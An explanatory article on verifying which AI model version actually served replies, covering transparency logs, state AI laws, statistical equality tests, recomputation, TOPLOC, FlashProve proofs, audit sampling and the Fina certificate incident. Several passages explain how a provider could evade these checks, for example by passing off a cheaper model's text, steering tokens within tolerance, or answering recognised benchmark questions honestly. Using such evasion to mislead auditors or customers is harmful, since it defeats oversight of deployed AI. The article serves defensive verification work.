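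The larger companies must describe their criteria for when a model has changed enough to need a new report, but they set those criteria themselves. Alder's company could decide that version 1.2 didn't qualify. Sending a model to an outsider mainly for evaluation doesn't count as deployment, so the audit copy wouldn't require a report either. The law treats unauthorized changes to the weights as a critical safety incident if they result in death or bodily injury, so the company might never have to report a substitution that looks harmless.

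Some other provisions of the law would make a voluntary digest more useful. Companies may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though the law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. A company that named one digest in its report and knowingly tested different weights might therefore break the law. A company that redacts information from a report, perhaps to protect a trade secret, must keep the original for five years. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as trusting companies to manage and disclose risks while government bodies verify their claims, but those bodies can't properly verify a test result unless they know which version of the model produced it.

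Illinois goes further on audits. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* explains that a law signed on July 7, 2026 requires developers with revenue above $500 million to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028. Penalties run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. According to the software distributor Carahsoft, the audit checks whether the company follows its published safety framework. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the company, and a summary and a redacted report must appear within 30 days. Neither Latham & Watkins nor Carahsoft mentions a duty to identify the version of a model, so an auditor could find all of a company's procedures in order without hashing any files.

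Other states are still working out their rules. According to the Transparency Coalition, California passed two more laws in 2026. SB 813 has a state agency convene working groups to set standards for organizations that verify AI companies' claims, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bans unregistered ones. Virginia told a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system. Each of these could require auditors to report the digest of any model they tested and who computed it. This requirement would add almost nothing to the cost of an audit with access to the weights, and would force auditors without that access to disclose that they lacked it.

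The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to calling for a digest. The 2025 version includes a documentation form with a field for evidence of the model's authenticity, where available. The form suggests a secure hash for a model distributed as files, but the web address for a service. Alder's address would stay the same through all six entries in its log, so it wouldn't identify the version. Companies also keep the form for regulators and don't have to publish it, so a customer might never see it.

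## Check the replies of a closed model

Alder's log can't show whether the company used the listed weights for a particular reply. Hardware attestation can, for customers who trust the chip's maker. Other methods start from the replies:

| Method | What the checker needs | Cost | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical test | Many replies, plus a trusted sample or the weights | Cents for a few hundred replies | A different model behind a sizable share of the replies |
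| Recomputation | The weights and a record of each request | About one extra pass through the text | A single reply that the model wouldn't have given |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The commitment, prompt, reply and proof | About 70–95 times the GPU time of processing the request | A single reply that doesn't follow from the committed weights |

### Compare many replies with a trusted sample

Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so many replies are better evidence of which model wrote them than a single reply is. Suppose that Alder, asked to name a fruit, answers "mango" 40% of the time, and a cheaper model does so 25% of the time. In 200 replies, Alder should answer "mango" about 80 times and the cheaper model about 50 times. Either count would rarely differ from these averages by more than 14.

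In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) developed a general test of whether a service runs the same model as a trusted copy. The tester collects replies from both, measures how much the two sets of text differ, and checks whether two sets from the same model would differ that much by chance. They validated several versions of the test on a million replies from five models, including quantized and watermarked variants. With about ten replies per prompt, the best version had a median detection rate of 77.4%. They also tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, and 11 gave replies that didn't match those from Meta's weights.

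A mismatch of this kind isn't proof of cheating. Honest hosts run the same model at different numerical precisions and with different settings, and each choice shifts the replies a little. *API-TAIL* (2026) presents a test that tries to accept all the legitimate variations and still catch a substitute. It relies on a setting called the temperature, $T$. A model gives each possible next token a score $z_i$, and the server turns the scores into probabilities:

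$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

If two tokens have scores of 2 and 0, the second has a 12% chance of being chosen at a temperature of 1 and a 27% chance at 2. An honest host that runs Larch at a high temperature will therefore produce some odd replies, but they look ordinary when the tester scores them at that temperature. A different model's replies tend to stay odd at every temperature.

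The study covered 143,955 replies, including some from 26 honest services running a Qwen or a Gemma model. Each audit used 200 requests, cost less than 16 cents in fees, and took two to eight minutes of GPU time. When a host substituted another model for 10% of replies, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Earlier tests, adjusted to accept the same legitimate variations, never detected it with 200 requests.

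The false alarm rate was at most 6.9% for any honest service. At that rate, an honest service audited every month would have a 58% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Requiring a second audit to confirm the first would reduce the false alarm rate to about 0.5%, but if each audit catches a 10% substitution 69% of the time, both would catch it only about half the time.

The tester also has to score every reply with the claimed model, which requires the model's weights. Anyone can do this for Larch, but only an auditor with access to the weights could do it for Alder.

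Without the weights, a tester needs a trusted source of replies to compare with. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used the official services as that source when it studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. It applied Gao, Liang and Guestrin's test to three of these services, covering eight model configurations. For example, one service's "GPT-5" and "GPT-4o-mini" gave replies that differed statistically from OpenAI's on sets of mathematics and science questions. According to the paper, passing the test doesn't certify faithful service, because the test covers only the sampled questions.

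Comparing replies with the official service's catches a dishonest reseller but not a dishonest developer, since the developer produces both sets. Alder's auditor could instead generate a reference set during the audit, on a machine the company doesn't control. Customers without an auditor could compare later replies with ones they saved on launch day, but this wouldn't show which weights produced either set.

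A company that expects to be tested can also cheat selectively. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) analyzes several ways: serving a quantized copy, randomly mixing genuine and substituted replies, recognizing benchmark questions and answering those honestly, and disclosing less information with each reply.

### Why an honest rerun can give a different reply

An auditor who has the weights can run the model again and compare the replies. But the second reply may differ even if the company was honest. Some of the variation is deliberate randomness, which the company can make repeatable by recording the random seed. It can also set the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the token with the highest score. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that commercial services still give varying replies at temperature zero, and so do popular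 open-source engines on a user's own hardware.

The main cause is other people's traffic. A server processes requests in batches, which grow when more people are using the service. Many GPU kernels divide long sums differently for different batch sizes, which changes the rounding, as it does in training. A token's score can therefore depend slightly on how many other requests arrived at the same time. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, this difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the reply then continues from a different token.

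Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen model the same question about Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York", and the other eight gave it as "New York City".

In September 2025 Thinking Machines published kernels that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 replies were identical. The first version was slow, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 in a test on a smaller model. The overhead has since fallen. DeepSeek and Thinking Machines both use deterministic software in production training runs, and Thinking Machines reports an overhead of about 5%. A company with a different serving system might have a higher overhead.

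Replies can still differ between chips after the batch problem is fixed. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same model, prompt and software can give different replies on different GPUs, even when the model always picks the top token. An auditor who wants an exact match should therefore use the same type of GPU as the company, or both should use slower software that fixes the order of arithmetic on every chip, as Gensyn did for training.

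### Recompute a reply from the weights

For Alder, recomputation could work like this:

1. The company signs a receipt for every reply. It contains digests of the full prompt and the reply, the random seed and other settings, and the log entry for the version used.
2. The auditor chooses some receipts after the replies have gone out, and obtains the matching conversations.
3. The auditor loads the logged weights and feeds in the prompt followed by the company's reply.
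4. At each position, the auditor checks whether the model would have picked the token that comes next.
5. The auditor publishes the number of replies checked and any that failed.

Feeding the company's reply into the model is better than generating a new one. If the auditor generated a new reply, a near tie between candidates for the tenth word could make the next 500 words different, whereas the same near tie causes only one mismatch when the company's reply is the input. Feeding in the reply is also faster, because a GPU can process all the tokens of a finished text at once but must generate new text one token at a time. Checking 1% of requests this way would add about 1% or less to the company's computing costs.

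If exact arithmetic isn't available, the auditor has to tolerate small differences. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) does this by comparing the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes to produce each token. The provider sends a compact fingerprint of the activations with the reply, made with a locality-sensitive hash, which, unlike an ordinary hash, gives similar outputs for similar inputs. The auditor recomputes the activations and checks whether the two fingerprints are close enough. In the paper's tests, this method detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision without a false alarm, including when the provider and the auditor used different types of GPU.

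Those tests used particular substitutions, so the perfect score doesn't mean that nobody could evade the method. A matching fingerprint shows that the claimed model processed the text, but not that it generated it. The company could have a small model write the reply, run Alder over the finished text, and record a genuine fingerprint. This could still save money, since processing a text takes less compute than generating one, so the auditor should also check how the tokens were chosen. Even then, a company could steer a reply by always taking its preferred word when two are close enough to fall within the tolerance.

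Recomputing a closed model's replies also requires someone with the weights to read the customer's conversation. A customer who distrusts the company may not want to share medical or legal questions with its auditor either. Customers could volunteer conversations for checking, or the auditor could run the check inside secure hardware.

### How FlashProve works

A zero-knowledge proof lets a customer check a model's replies without having its weights. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype it built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes the aim as letting a provider commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it.

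It may seem odd that a laptop can check a calculation that it couldn't perform. Matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a language model's work, gives a simple example. Suppose that somebody claims that $AB = C$ for three large square matrices. Instead of multiplying $A$ by $B$, a checker can pick a random vector $r$ and test whether

$$A(Br) = Cr$$

If the matrices have 5,000 rows and columns, the full product takes 125 billion multiplications, and this test takes 75 million. If $C$ is wrong anywhere, the two sides will almost certainly differ, as long as nobody could predict $r$. FlashProve also uses random tests that a false calculation is overwhelmingly likely to fail, but its task is harder because the checker mustn't see the matrices.

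The team tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion weights. 孙 (2026), in *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包*, gives a detailed account of the technical report. The process has four steps:

1. **Commit to the weights.** The provider encodes the weights and computes a short commitment to them. This took about 39 minutes for Maverick. The customer downloads about 6.5 MB of data once.
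2. **Run the model.** The provider's ordinary servers answer the question and send the reply immediately. The provider keeps a full record of the request.
3. **Produce the proof.** Separate hardware repeats the calculation and records the result of each operation, such as a matrix multiplication or a rounding. It then produces a proof that these operations followed the rules, used the committed weights and led to the reply. One H100 GPU took about 58 seconds for a single request, or 223 seconds for a batch of 24.
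4. **Verify it.** The customer's software combines the commitment, prompt, reply and proof. The proof is about 19 MB, and checking it takes 17 seconds on 24 processor threads or 21 seconds on one. It doesn't need a GPU.

Much of the speed comes from Maverick's mixture-of-experts design. Many of its layers contain 128 alternative sets of weights, called experts, and use only one of these for each token, plus a shared expert. About 17 billion of the 400 billion weights are active for each token, so FlashProve has to prove only the computation that uses them. It also proves that the model selected the right expert, without revealing which one.

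An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens for the same model on a small desktop machine. Its proof was 93.6 GB and took 17.7 hours to check. The two systems ran different tasks on different hardware, so comparing their numbers doesn't fairly measure progress, but a 19 MB file that a phone could download is more useful. Another recent system, *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026), proves all the tokens that a model generates, at 86 tokens per minute for Google's small Gemma 3 and 174 for the much older GPT-2. Checking takes between 1 and 3.7 seconds.

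### What one FlashProve proof covers

FlashProve's most quoted speed is 110 tokens per second, which counts every token in the 1,024-token window, including the prompt. In the main test, each proof checked only the first output token, showing that the committed model gave it the highest score.

A proof that covers only the first word would be a poor guarantee for a real reply, because the company could use Alder for that word and a cheaper model for the rest. According to 孙, the team also tried checking every token of the reply and found no measurable increase in proving time. This makes sense because processing the window already produces the model's scores at every position. Counting only the checked reply tokens, the speed was about 39 tokens per second. Anyone who relies on such proofs should check that the proofs cover the whole reply.

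In the team's tests, FlashProve took about 72 times as much GPU time to prove a batch of 24 requests as vLLM took to process the input text, a step called prefill, with the same model on eight H100s. At the heaviest load, it took about 94 times as much. Writing a reply usually takes more GPU time than reading text of the same length, so the overhead relative to an entire conversation should be lower.

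Several limits matter for a service like Alder:

- The window is only 1,024 tokens for the prompt and reply together. Many chatbot conversations are longer, and an AI agent's session can be hundreds of times longer.
- The proof applies to an integer version of the model, which the team made from somebody else's four-bit copy. If Alder's servers use ordinary floating-point arithmetic, an honest reply may occasionally contain a token that the integer version wouldn't have picked.
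- The customer needs the complete input to check the proof. If Alder has a hidden system prompt, the company would have to publish it, or extend the proof to show that the hidden text matches a logged commitment.
- The architecture isn't secret, so a company would have to reveal how many layers and experts its model has.
- The proof arrives after the reply. A customer could act on a malicious answer before learning that it was false.

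FlashProve also carries the usual risks of new cryptographic software. Claude helped build it, and the team wrote machine-checked proofs of the main security properties because Claude's choices can be hard to audit (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*). The system has two verifiers, a fast one in C++ and a slow one in the proof language Lean. They gave the same result on every test proof, but the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*). Nobody has formally verified the prover. A bug there could leak information about the company's weights, but it shouldn't let a false proof pass, because the verifier determines which proofs are accepted. Customers therefore have more to lose from a bug in the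 verifier.

FlashProve relies on hash functions, and Anthropic expects it to withstand quantum computers (Razzaq, 2026, *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*). That would be useful for proofs that someone may need to check years later.

A valid proof also doesn't show what else the company did. 孙 discusses a proposal for regulators to demand proofs of inference from companies that have promised not to train stronger models on their chips. The proofs could show that the companies did the reported inference, but couldn't rule out that they also trained models. Similarly, a proof for one of Alder's replies provides no evidence about a reply that came without one.

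Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту*, reports that neither Anthropic nor any other lab plans to deploy FlashProve. FlashProve shows that proofs for a model of this size are possible, but for now customers can't ask for them.

### Why the commitment still needs a log

FlashProve connects a reply to a commitment, but it doesn't ensure that every customer gets the same commitment. Suppose that Alder's company makes two commitments, one for the audited weights and one for a version that favors the company's products. It gives the first to the auditor and most customers, and the second to a few journalists. The journalists' software would accept every proof, because the biased model did produce the replies.

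A public log prevents this if the customer's software accepts only commitments that appear in it. The biased version would then need its own entry, which the auditor and everyone else could see. Witnesses would stop the company from hiding that entry with a split view.

The log entry also has to connect the commitment to the model the auditor tested. A FlashProve commitment isn't the SHA-256 digest of a weights file, so an outsider can't compare the two. The auditor should convert the audited weights to the integer version, run the commitment step or watch it run, and sign a statement linking the result to the original digest. Repeating the safety tests on the integer version would also be sensible.

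Pogorelec says one commitment covers about 16 million requests. A busy service would use several, and each would need a log entry and a signed link to the audited weights. Otherwise the company could introduce a different model when it replaced an old commitment.

### How many replies to check

Suppose that a company substitutes a fraction $f$ of its replies and a checker examines $k$ of them at random. If each check is reliable, the chance of catching at least one substitution is:

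$$P = 1 - (1-f)^k$$

For a 95% chance, $k$ has to be about $3/f$. The last column in this table is the time that one H100 would need to produce the proofs, using FlashProve's figure of 223 seconds for 24 requests:

| Share of replies substituted | Checks for a 95% chance | GPU time to prove them |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 4.5 minutes |
| 1% | 299 | 46 minutes |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 7.7 hours |
| One in a million | About 3 million | About 7,700 hours |

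A few hundred checks are therefore enough to discourage a company from answering with a cheaper model to save money. Replacing 1% of replies wouldn't save much, and replacing more would be easy to catch.

The formula applies to recomputation and proofs, which can expose a single false reply, but not to the statistical tests, which need a pattern across many replies. It also assumes that the company can't predict which replies somebody will check. If the company knew in advance, it could use the real Alder for those replies and a substitute for the rest.

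One way to prevent this is to fix the replies first and choose afterward. At the end of each day, the company could put all its signed receipts into a Merkle tree and log the root. An independent organization would then publish a random number $b$, and the company would have to prove every reply whose receipt $R$ satisfied

$$H(R \,\|\, b) \bmod 100 = 0$$

This selects about 1% of replies, and each customer can work out which of their own replies are selected. A selected reply without a proof must count as a failure. Otherwise, a company that had used another model could claim that its proving machine had crashed.

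Substitution aimed at a few people is much harder to catch by random checks. Suppose that Alder answers 100 million questions a day and gives biased replies to five journalists, who ask 20 questions each. That is 100 biased replies, or one in a million. An auditor using test accounts would never see one, because only the journalists get them. An auditor who sampled the real traffic would need about 3 million checks to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

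The journalists are in a far better position. If every reply they get is biased, one check is enough. If only one in 20 is biased, 59 random checks give them a 95% chance of finding at least one. They need fewer if they pick questions where somebody would gain most from a biased answer. Customers should therefore be able to demand proofs for replies they choose, up to a monthly limit, as well as receiving proofs for random ones.

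Random proofs across the whole service would still help if there were enough of them. Proving 1% of 100 million replies a day would take a million daily checks. Each day's checks would include, on average, one of the journalists' 100 biased replies, giving a 63% chance of exposure on the first day and 95% within three days. But if the company replaced only five replies, perhaps in the week before an election, the checks would have a 95% chance of missing all five.

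### What it would cost to prove 1% of requests

At FlashProve's measured speed, a proof takes 9.3 seconds of GPU time, so a million proofs a day would require about 108 H100s running continuously. If renting an H100 costs $3 an hour, the proofs would cost roughly $7,800 a day, or $2.8 million a year, which is less than a cent each. They would also take up about 19 TB a day, and the company would need a new commitment every 16 days.

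Proving 1% of requests at 72 to 94 times the normal GPU time would add 72% to 94% to the existing service's prefill cost. The total bill would rise by a smaller percentage because it also covers writing the replies. Proving 0.1% would add 7% to 9% to the prefill cost and still produce 100,000 checks a day, which is plenty to catch a company that cuts corners on a large scale.

These estimates are for a model with 17 billion active weights and requests of 1,024 tokens. If proving time rose in proportion to length, a 100,000-token agent session would take about 15 minutes of GPU time to prove. It would actually take longer because the model compares each token with all the earlier ones. A larger model would also take longer. But proofs have become much faster. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes a talk by Bing-Jyue Chen of the University of Illinois on how researchers have narrowed the gap over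 the last two years, and describes real-time proofs for frontier models as increasingly plausible in the coming years.

Proofs can already be produced with less computation if the checker accepts a weaker guarantee. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the provider records the steps of a calculation in a Merkle tree and opens only a few randomly chosen paths through it. In tests on Llama-2-7B, this avoided proving times that would otherwise run to minutes. If the provider ran a completely different model, most paths would contain errors, so checking a few would probably expose the switch. A small, deliberate change to one part of the calculation could escape detection. Opening entries may also reveal some of the model's internal numbers, which a company with secret weights might not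 accept.

The most practical arrangement for Alder today is for an auditor with the weights to recompute about 1% of replies, using a public random number to select them from the conversations of customers who have agreed to share. This costs far less than FlashProve and works for long conversations. Customers who can't share their conversations would have to rely on attestation until the company can offer proofs. In the meantime, statistical tests are cheap enough for anyone to run. A journalist who suspects a biased reply should save it with its receipt, because an investigator can recompute it later if the company has kept the weights.

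## Monitor the log and respond to a mismatch

Log entries, receipts and proofs are useful only if someone checks them. In 2025, a company that runs its own log monitor failed to notice unauthorized certificates for one of its best-known services.

### The certificates for 1.1.1.1

Cloudflare's service at the address 1.1.1.1 translates names such as example.com into numerical addresses for millions of devices. According to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued twelve certificates for that address without permission between February 2024 and August 2025. Fina entered them in public logs. It revoked five within 33 minutes, but the other seven stayed valid for nine days to more than three months.

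| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| February 18, 2024 | Fina issues the first certificate |
| September 1, 2025, 05:23 | Somebody posts about the certificates on the forum Hacker News |
| September 2, 04:50 | Cloudflare receives a private report and mishandles it |
| September 3, 02:35 | Cloudflare mishandles a second private report |
| September 3, 10:59 | Cloudflare's team sees a report on a public mailing list |
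| September 3, 12:16 | Cloudflare notifies Fina and Microsoft |
| September 3, 21:27 | Microsoft says it is blocking the certificates |
| September 4, 06:33 | Fina revokes the last one |

Fina revoked all the certificates within 20 hours of the mailing-list report, but nobody had raised the alarm in the 18-plus months before it. Cloudflare gave three reasons for missing the certificates. Its monitor didn't send alerts about certificates for IP addresses. It hadn't filtered its alerts well enough for staff to keep up with them. And because the alerts were so noisy, it hadn't turned them on for all of its domains.

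To impersonate the service, an attacker would have needed a certificate's private key, a way to intercept traffic, and a victim whose software trusted Fina. Windows trusted Fina by default, but Chrome, Firefox, Android and Apple's systems did not. The security blog Unmitigated Risk (2025) concluded that this exposed users of Microsoft Edge and other programs that rely on Windows' list of authorities. Cloudflare found no evidence of an attack. Fina said it had made the certificates for internal tests, entered the wrong addresses and destroyed the keys, but Cloudflare could not confirm that the keys were gone.

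The discovery also took some luck. Browsers require certificates to be logged, but most programs that look up addresses don't, so Fina could have left these certificates out of the logs. In *Financijska agencija (Fina): Mis-issued certificates*, Perincic acknowledged on Fina's behalf 33 valid certificates of another type that Fina had never logged.

Fina's yearly audits hadn't caught the problem either. Its internal reviewers checked a sample of certificates but mistakenly left out test certificates, so the sample couldn't have included any of the twelve. A random 3% sample, the rate that Unmitigated Risk mentions for another authority, would have had about a 31% chance of including at least one. An AI company that chooses which versions its auditor sees could create the same blind spot, deliberately or not.

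Cloudflare promised better alerts and better handling of reports, and later that month it added detailed certificate data to Radar, its public statistics site (Cloudflare, 2025). Fina banned such test certificates, began checking new certificates automatically for errors, and hired a new auditor at the Croatian regulator's request. In March 2026 Microsoft proposed requiring certificate authorities to disclose every incident publicly, and said it planned to keep a list of approved logs (Goodley, 2026, *Microsoft Face to Face 67 Presentation*). The presentation doesn't mention Fina, so the timing may be a coincidence.

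### Who knows which versions are legitimate

Treitz (2026), in *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*, observes that whether a certificate is rogue depends on what the domain's owner knows. Cloudflare knew which certificates it had ordered and wanted to expose the others, but an AI company that logs a biased version of its model itself won't report it.

Someone else therefore needs a separate record of which versions are legitimate. No organization appears to have this job for AI models yet, but there are several candidates:

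| Candidate | What it could check | Why it would bother | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor | Whether logged weights match the copy it tested | Fees and reputation | The company may be paying it |
| Large customer | Whether its own replies come from the version it approved | It bears the cost of bad replies | Sees only its own traffic |
| Regulator | Secret files and internal records, if the law lets it demand them | Legal duty | Slow, with few specialists |
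| Researcher | Public entries, open weights and patterns in replies | Publications and bounties | No steady funding or access to secret weights |
| Competing firm | Announcements, public entries and replies | A rival's scandal brings it customers | Has a motive to exaggerate |

The auditor is the best monitor for Alder, because anyone can compare its signed list of tested digests with the log. The auditor's contract should run for a fixed term, so that the company can't dismiss it after a bad finding. Large customers should run monitors too, since they can supply evidence from their own traffic. Competitors may well be the most active monitors, and their bias matters little if others can verify what they find.

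The publisher of an open model has a good reason to check the companies that host it. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, found widespread differences between its own service and other companies' versions. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains that the company worried users would blame the model for a host's mistakes. Moonshot released a set of tests, covering areas such as image input, long answers and tool use, and promised a public leaderboard of hosts. A full run took about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each, or about 240 GPU-hours, which a company can easily afford but a volunteer may not be able to.

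Monitors make mistakes as well. *Certificate Transparency Revisited* compared the search results of six outside certificate monitors over 52 days and found 14 potential design or implementation issues. A customer with a lot at stake should use two monitors that don't share software.

### A monitor's routine

For Alder, a monitor could do the following every hour:

1. Fetch the latest checkpoint and verify a consistency proof from the one it saved last time.
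2. Check that enough witnesses have signed, and compare the checkpoint with those that customers and other monitors hold.
3. Download every new entry, and raise an alert if any is unavailable.
4. Match each entry to an announced release and to the auditor's signed list.
5. Look for announced releases that have no entry.
6. Check the digests and log receipts that customers send in.

Reading the log can't replace the last step, because only the customer who was promised an entry has the evidence if the log's operator breaks that promise. Treitz analyzed this problem formally for website certificates and found that the basic system identifies the guilty party only if the log's operator is honest. Having a monitor check receipts collected from users, as Chrome does for some of them, removes the need for that assumption, but having users exchange checkpoints doesn't.

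The monitor also has to avoid Cloudflare's problem with noise. If Alder's company changed a prompt or filter ten times a day and the weights twice a month, the log would gain 3,650 minor entries and 24 major ones a year. A weekly summary is enough for most of the minor entries. New weights without an audit, such as version 1.2 on May 6, should be reported to a person the same day. Conflicting checkpoints, an unknown signer or a second manifest for the same version should alert someone immediately, even at night. A named person should have to answer each alert, and the auditor should occasionally log a harmless test entry to check that the alert arrives.

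### What Sigstore's monitor does

Sigstore's free program rekor-monitor covers part of this routine. It saves a checkpoint and verifies that the next one extends it, according to Sigstore's *Using rekor-monitor to Scan Your Transparency Logs*. It also searches entries for chosen identities or keys. Anyone with a GitHub repository can schedule it to run there hourly, and it reports matches by email or by opening an issue in the repository.

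In December 2025, Trail of Bits added support for the second version of Rekor and a check that signers' certificates come from trusted authorities. A hosted service where people could sign up for alerts through a web form was then only a possible next step.

A publisher setting up the tool should search older entries separately, because Sigstore's *rekor-monitor* (2024) warns that monitoring starts from the latest checkpoint. The publisher also has to track new logs, since Sigstore plans to replace each Rekor v2 log with a newer one over time.

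The tool would alert Larch's company if a thief signed a model with the company's identity. An outsider couldn't use it to detect that the company had released an unaudited version, because it doesn't compare log entries with announcements or audits. Somebody would have to write code for that, which would mostly involve comparing two lists. Getting companies and auditors to publish the lists in a consistent format would probably take longer.

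### How to investigate a failed check

Most mismatches will probably have boring explanations. Someone whose copy of a model fails the check could work through them in this order, keeping the original file untouched throughout:

1. **Corrupt download.** Download the file again. If the second copy passes, compare the two, since a server could also have sent an altered file once and the right one afterward.
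2. **Changed metadata.** Hash the weights separately from the descriptions, and look for a newer signed manifest.
3. **Different quantization.** Check who made the copy, which type it is and which recipe they used. Two files labeled "4-bit Larch" can both be honest.
4. **Different build environment.** Repeat the quantization with the recorded compiler and processor settings. If the result matches the suspect file exactly, the environment explains the difference.
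5. **Preserve the evidence.** Save the file, manifest, signatures, log proof, checkpoint, download address and time. Log a digest of the whole collection, so that nobody can later claim it was assembled after the dispute began.
6. **Repeat from another network.** Use a different account and device too. If only one customer gets the odd file, somebody may be targeting them.
7. **Notify the publisher.** Include enough detail for its staff to repeat the check, and set a deadline for a reply.
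8. **Disclose.** Publish the evidence, but remove private conversations.

If the publisher is a suspect, an investigator should finish steps 5 and 6 before notifying anyone. *Real Money, Fake Models* audited unofficial services without contacting them, because the sellers might have changed how those services behaved. If users are in immediate danger, though, a quick warning is worth the risk of losing some evidence.

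*Incident Report* (Zhang, 2025) gives an example of a useful disclosure. The mailing-list post about Fina listed each certificate's serial number, links to its public records, and the rules it appeared to break. By the next day, other people searching the same records had found a certificate for Oracle's address 2.2.2.2 and several for addresses on private networks. Cloudflare had mishandled two private reports by then, so it took the public post to get the certificates revoked.

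### A mismatch with a harmless cause

An engineer working with the vLLM inference engine tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 on 4,000 requests, many of which required the model to call a tool, such as a search program. The official service made 1,286 valid calls, while the engineer's copy made only 218. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes the investigation, which could easily have ended in an accusation that one of the two was running a different model.

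The engineer first built the full prompt by hand and sent it to the model directly, bypassing vLLM's own formatting. Most of the failures disappeared, which pointed to the formatting rather than the weights. There turned out to be three faults:

- vLLM passed only declared settings to the chat template, for security reasons. It therefore dropped an undeclared one that marks where the model's turn begins, and the model often carried on with plain text instead of answering.
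- vLLM converted empty messages into a list, and the template printed the list's code into the prompt.
- vLLM rejected tool calls whose labels departed slightly from the expected format. The official service avoided the problem by correcting old labels before the model saw them.

After fixes to the template, the copy made about 1,000 valid calls. More than 300 others still failed, partly because vLLM had no equivalent of the official service's component that stops the model from calling tools it hasn't been offered.

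The weights were genuine, and these faults came from how the engine used the template, so comparing digests wouldn't have found them. A manifest for the official service that listed the label correction and the tool restriction would have shortened the search.

### A mismatch caused by substitution

Suppose a newspaper downloads a four-bit copy of Larch whose digest doesn't match the log. Three independent rebuilders have already confirmed the logged file.

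A second download gives the same wrong digest, so the file wasn't corrupted in transfer. The metadata and recipe are identical, and 720 of the 723 tensors match. A different quantization type would have changed far more tensors. A different compiler usually would too, though Liu and Tsai found untampered files that differed in a single tensor because zero can be stored in two ways. The newspaper therefore converts the stored codes back to weights and finds that thousands of weights have different values. The scales are the same as in the logged file, whereas a legitimate rounding difference would normally change them.

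The newspaper saves everything. A reporter then downloads the model at home with a new account and gets the file that matches the log. The hub has delivered two different files under one name, sending the altered one only to the newspaper's account.

That shows that the file was swapped but not who swapped it. If the altered file came with its own manifest and a valid signature from Larch's company, the company or somebody using its identity signed it. If it came with the ordinary manifest and doesn't match it, the suspects are the hub and anyone who broke into it. The newspaper should publish what it found without naming a culprit.

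Substitution is harder to establish for a service that only returns text. *Real Money, Fake Models* found that Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of a set of medical questions correctly through Google's service and about 37% through each of three unofficial ones. The Kimi case shows that a genuine model can also do very badly when a host misconfigures it, so low scores alone don't prove substitution. The researchers also used fingerprinting, which sends chosen questions and estimates which known model answered them. Of 24 services and models tested this way, 11 failed and another three deviated substantially. The paper treats a match with a different model as evidence of substitution, but not proof. Four of the 17 sellers it identified have since shut down, so it helps to save evidence early.

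### Evidence that a third party can verify

An accuser may be mistaken or lying, so the best evidence is something only the accused could have produced, such as inconsistent statements signed by a log, which *Aggregation-Based Certificate Transparency Gossip* (2018) calls binding evidence. Suspicious entries are weaker evidence, and *Certificate Transparency with Privacy* (2017) notes that a badly issued certificate can't conclusively prove misbehavior.

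| Evidence | Who can verify it | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Two signed checkpoints that can't belong to the same log | Anyone | The operator, or someone with its key, signed two histories |
| Two signed manifests for one version | Anyone | The publisher, or someone using its identity, signed both |
| A signed receipt for a reply that the listed weights couldn't have produced | Someone with the weights | The receipt is false |
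| An unsigned file that doesn't match the log | Anyone can hash it | The file differs, but the accuser could have altered it |
| A screenshot of a reply | Nobody | Very little |

A failed zero-knowledge proof, like an unsigned file, doesn't prove the company is at fault, because the customer could have damaged a valid proof. The company should therefore sign each proof together with the reply. Customers should refuse a service that won't sign anything, since they couldn't prove a complaint against it.

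### Why detection needs a penalty

Treitz treats punishment as outside the protocol, so someone else has to supply it. Suppose that a company gains $G$ from a substitution, faces a probability $p$ that somebody will detect and prove it, and would then lose $C$. A company that cares only about money will be deterred if

$$pC > G$$

If a biased version of Alder is worth $10 million to its company, a 95% chance of a $1 million fine won't deter the company, because the fine costs it only $950,000 on average. Better monitoring can't fix this, because the company would lose only $1 million even if it were certain to be caught. The penalty has to exceed $10 million.

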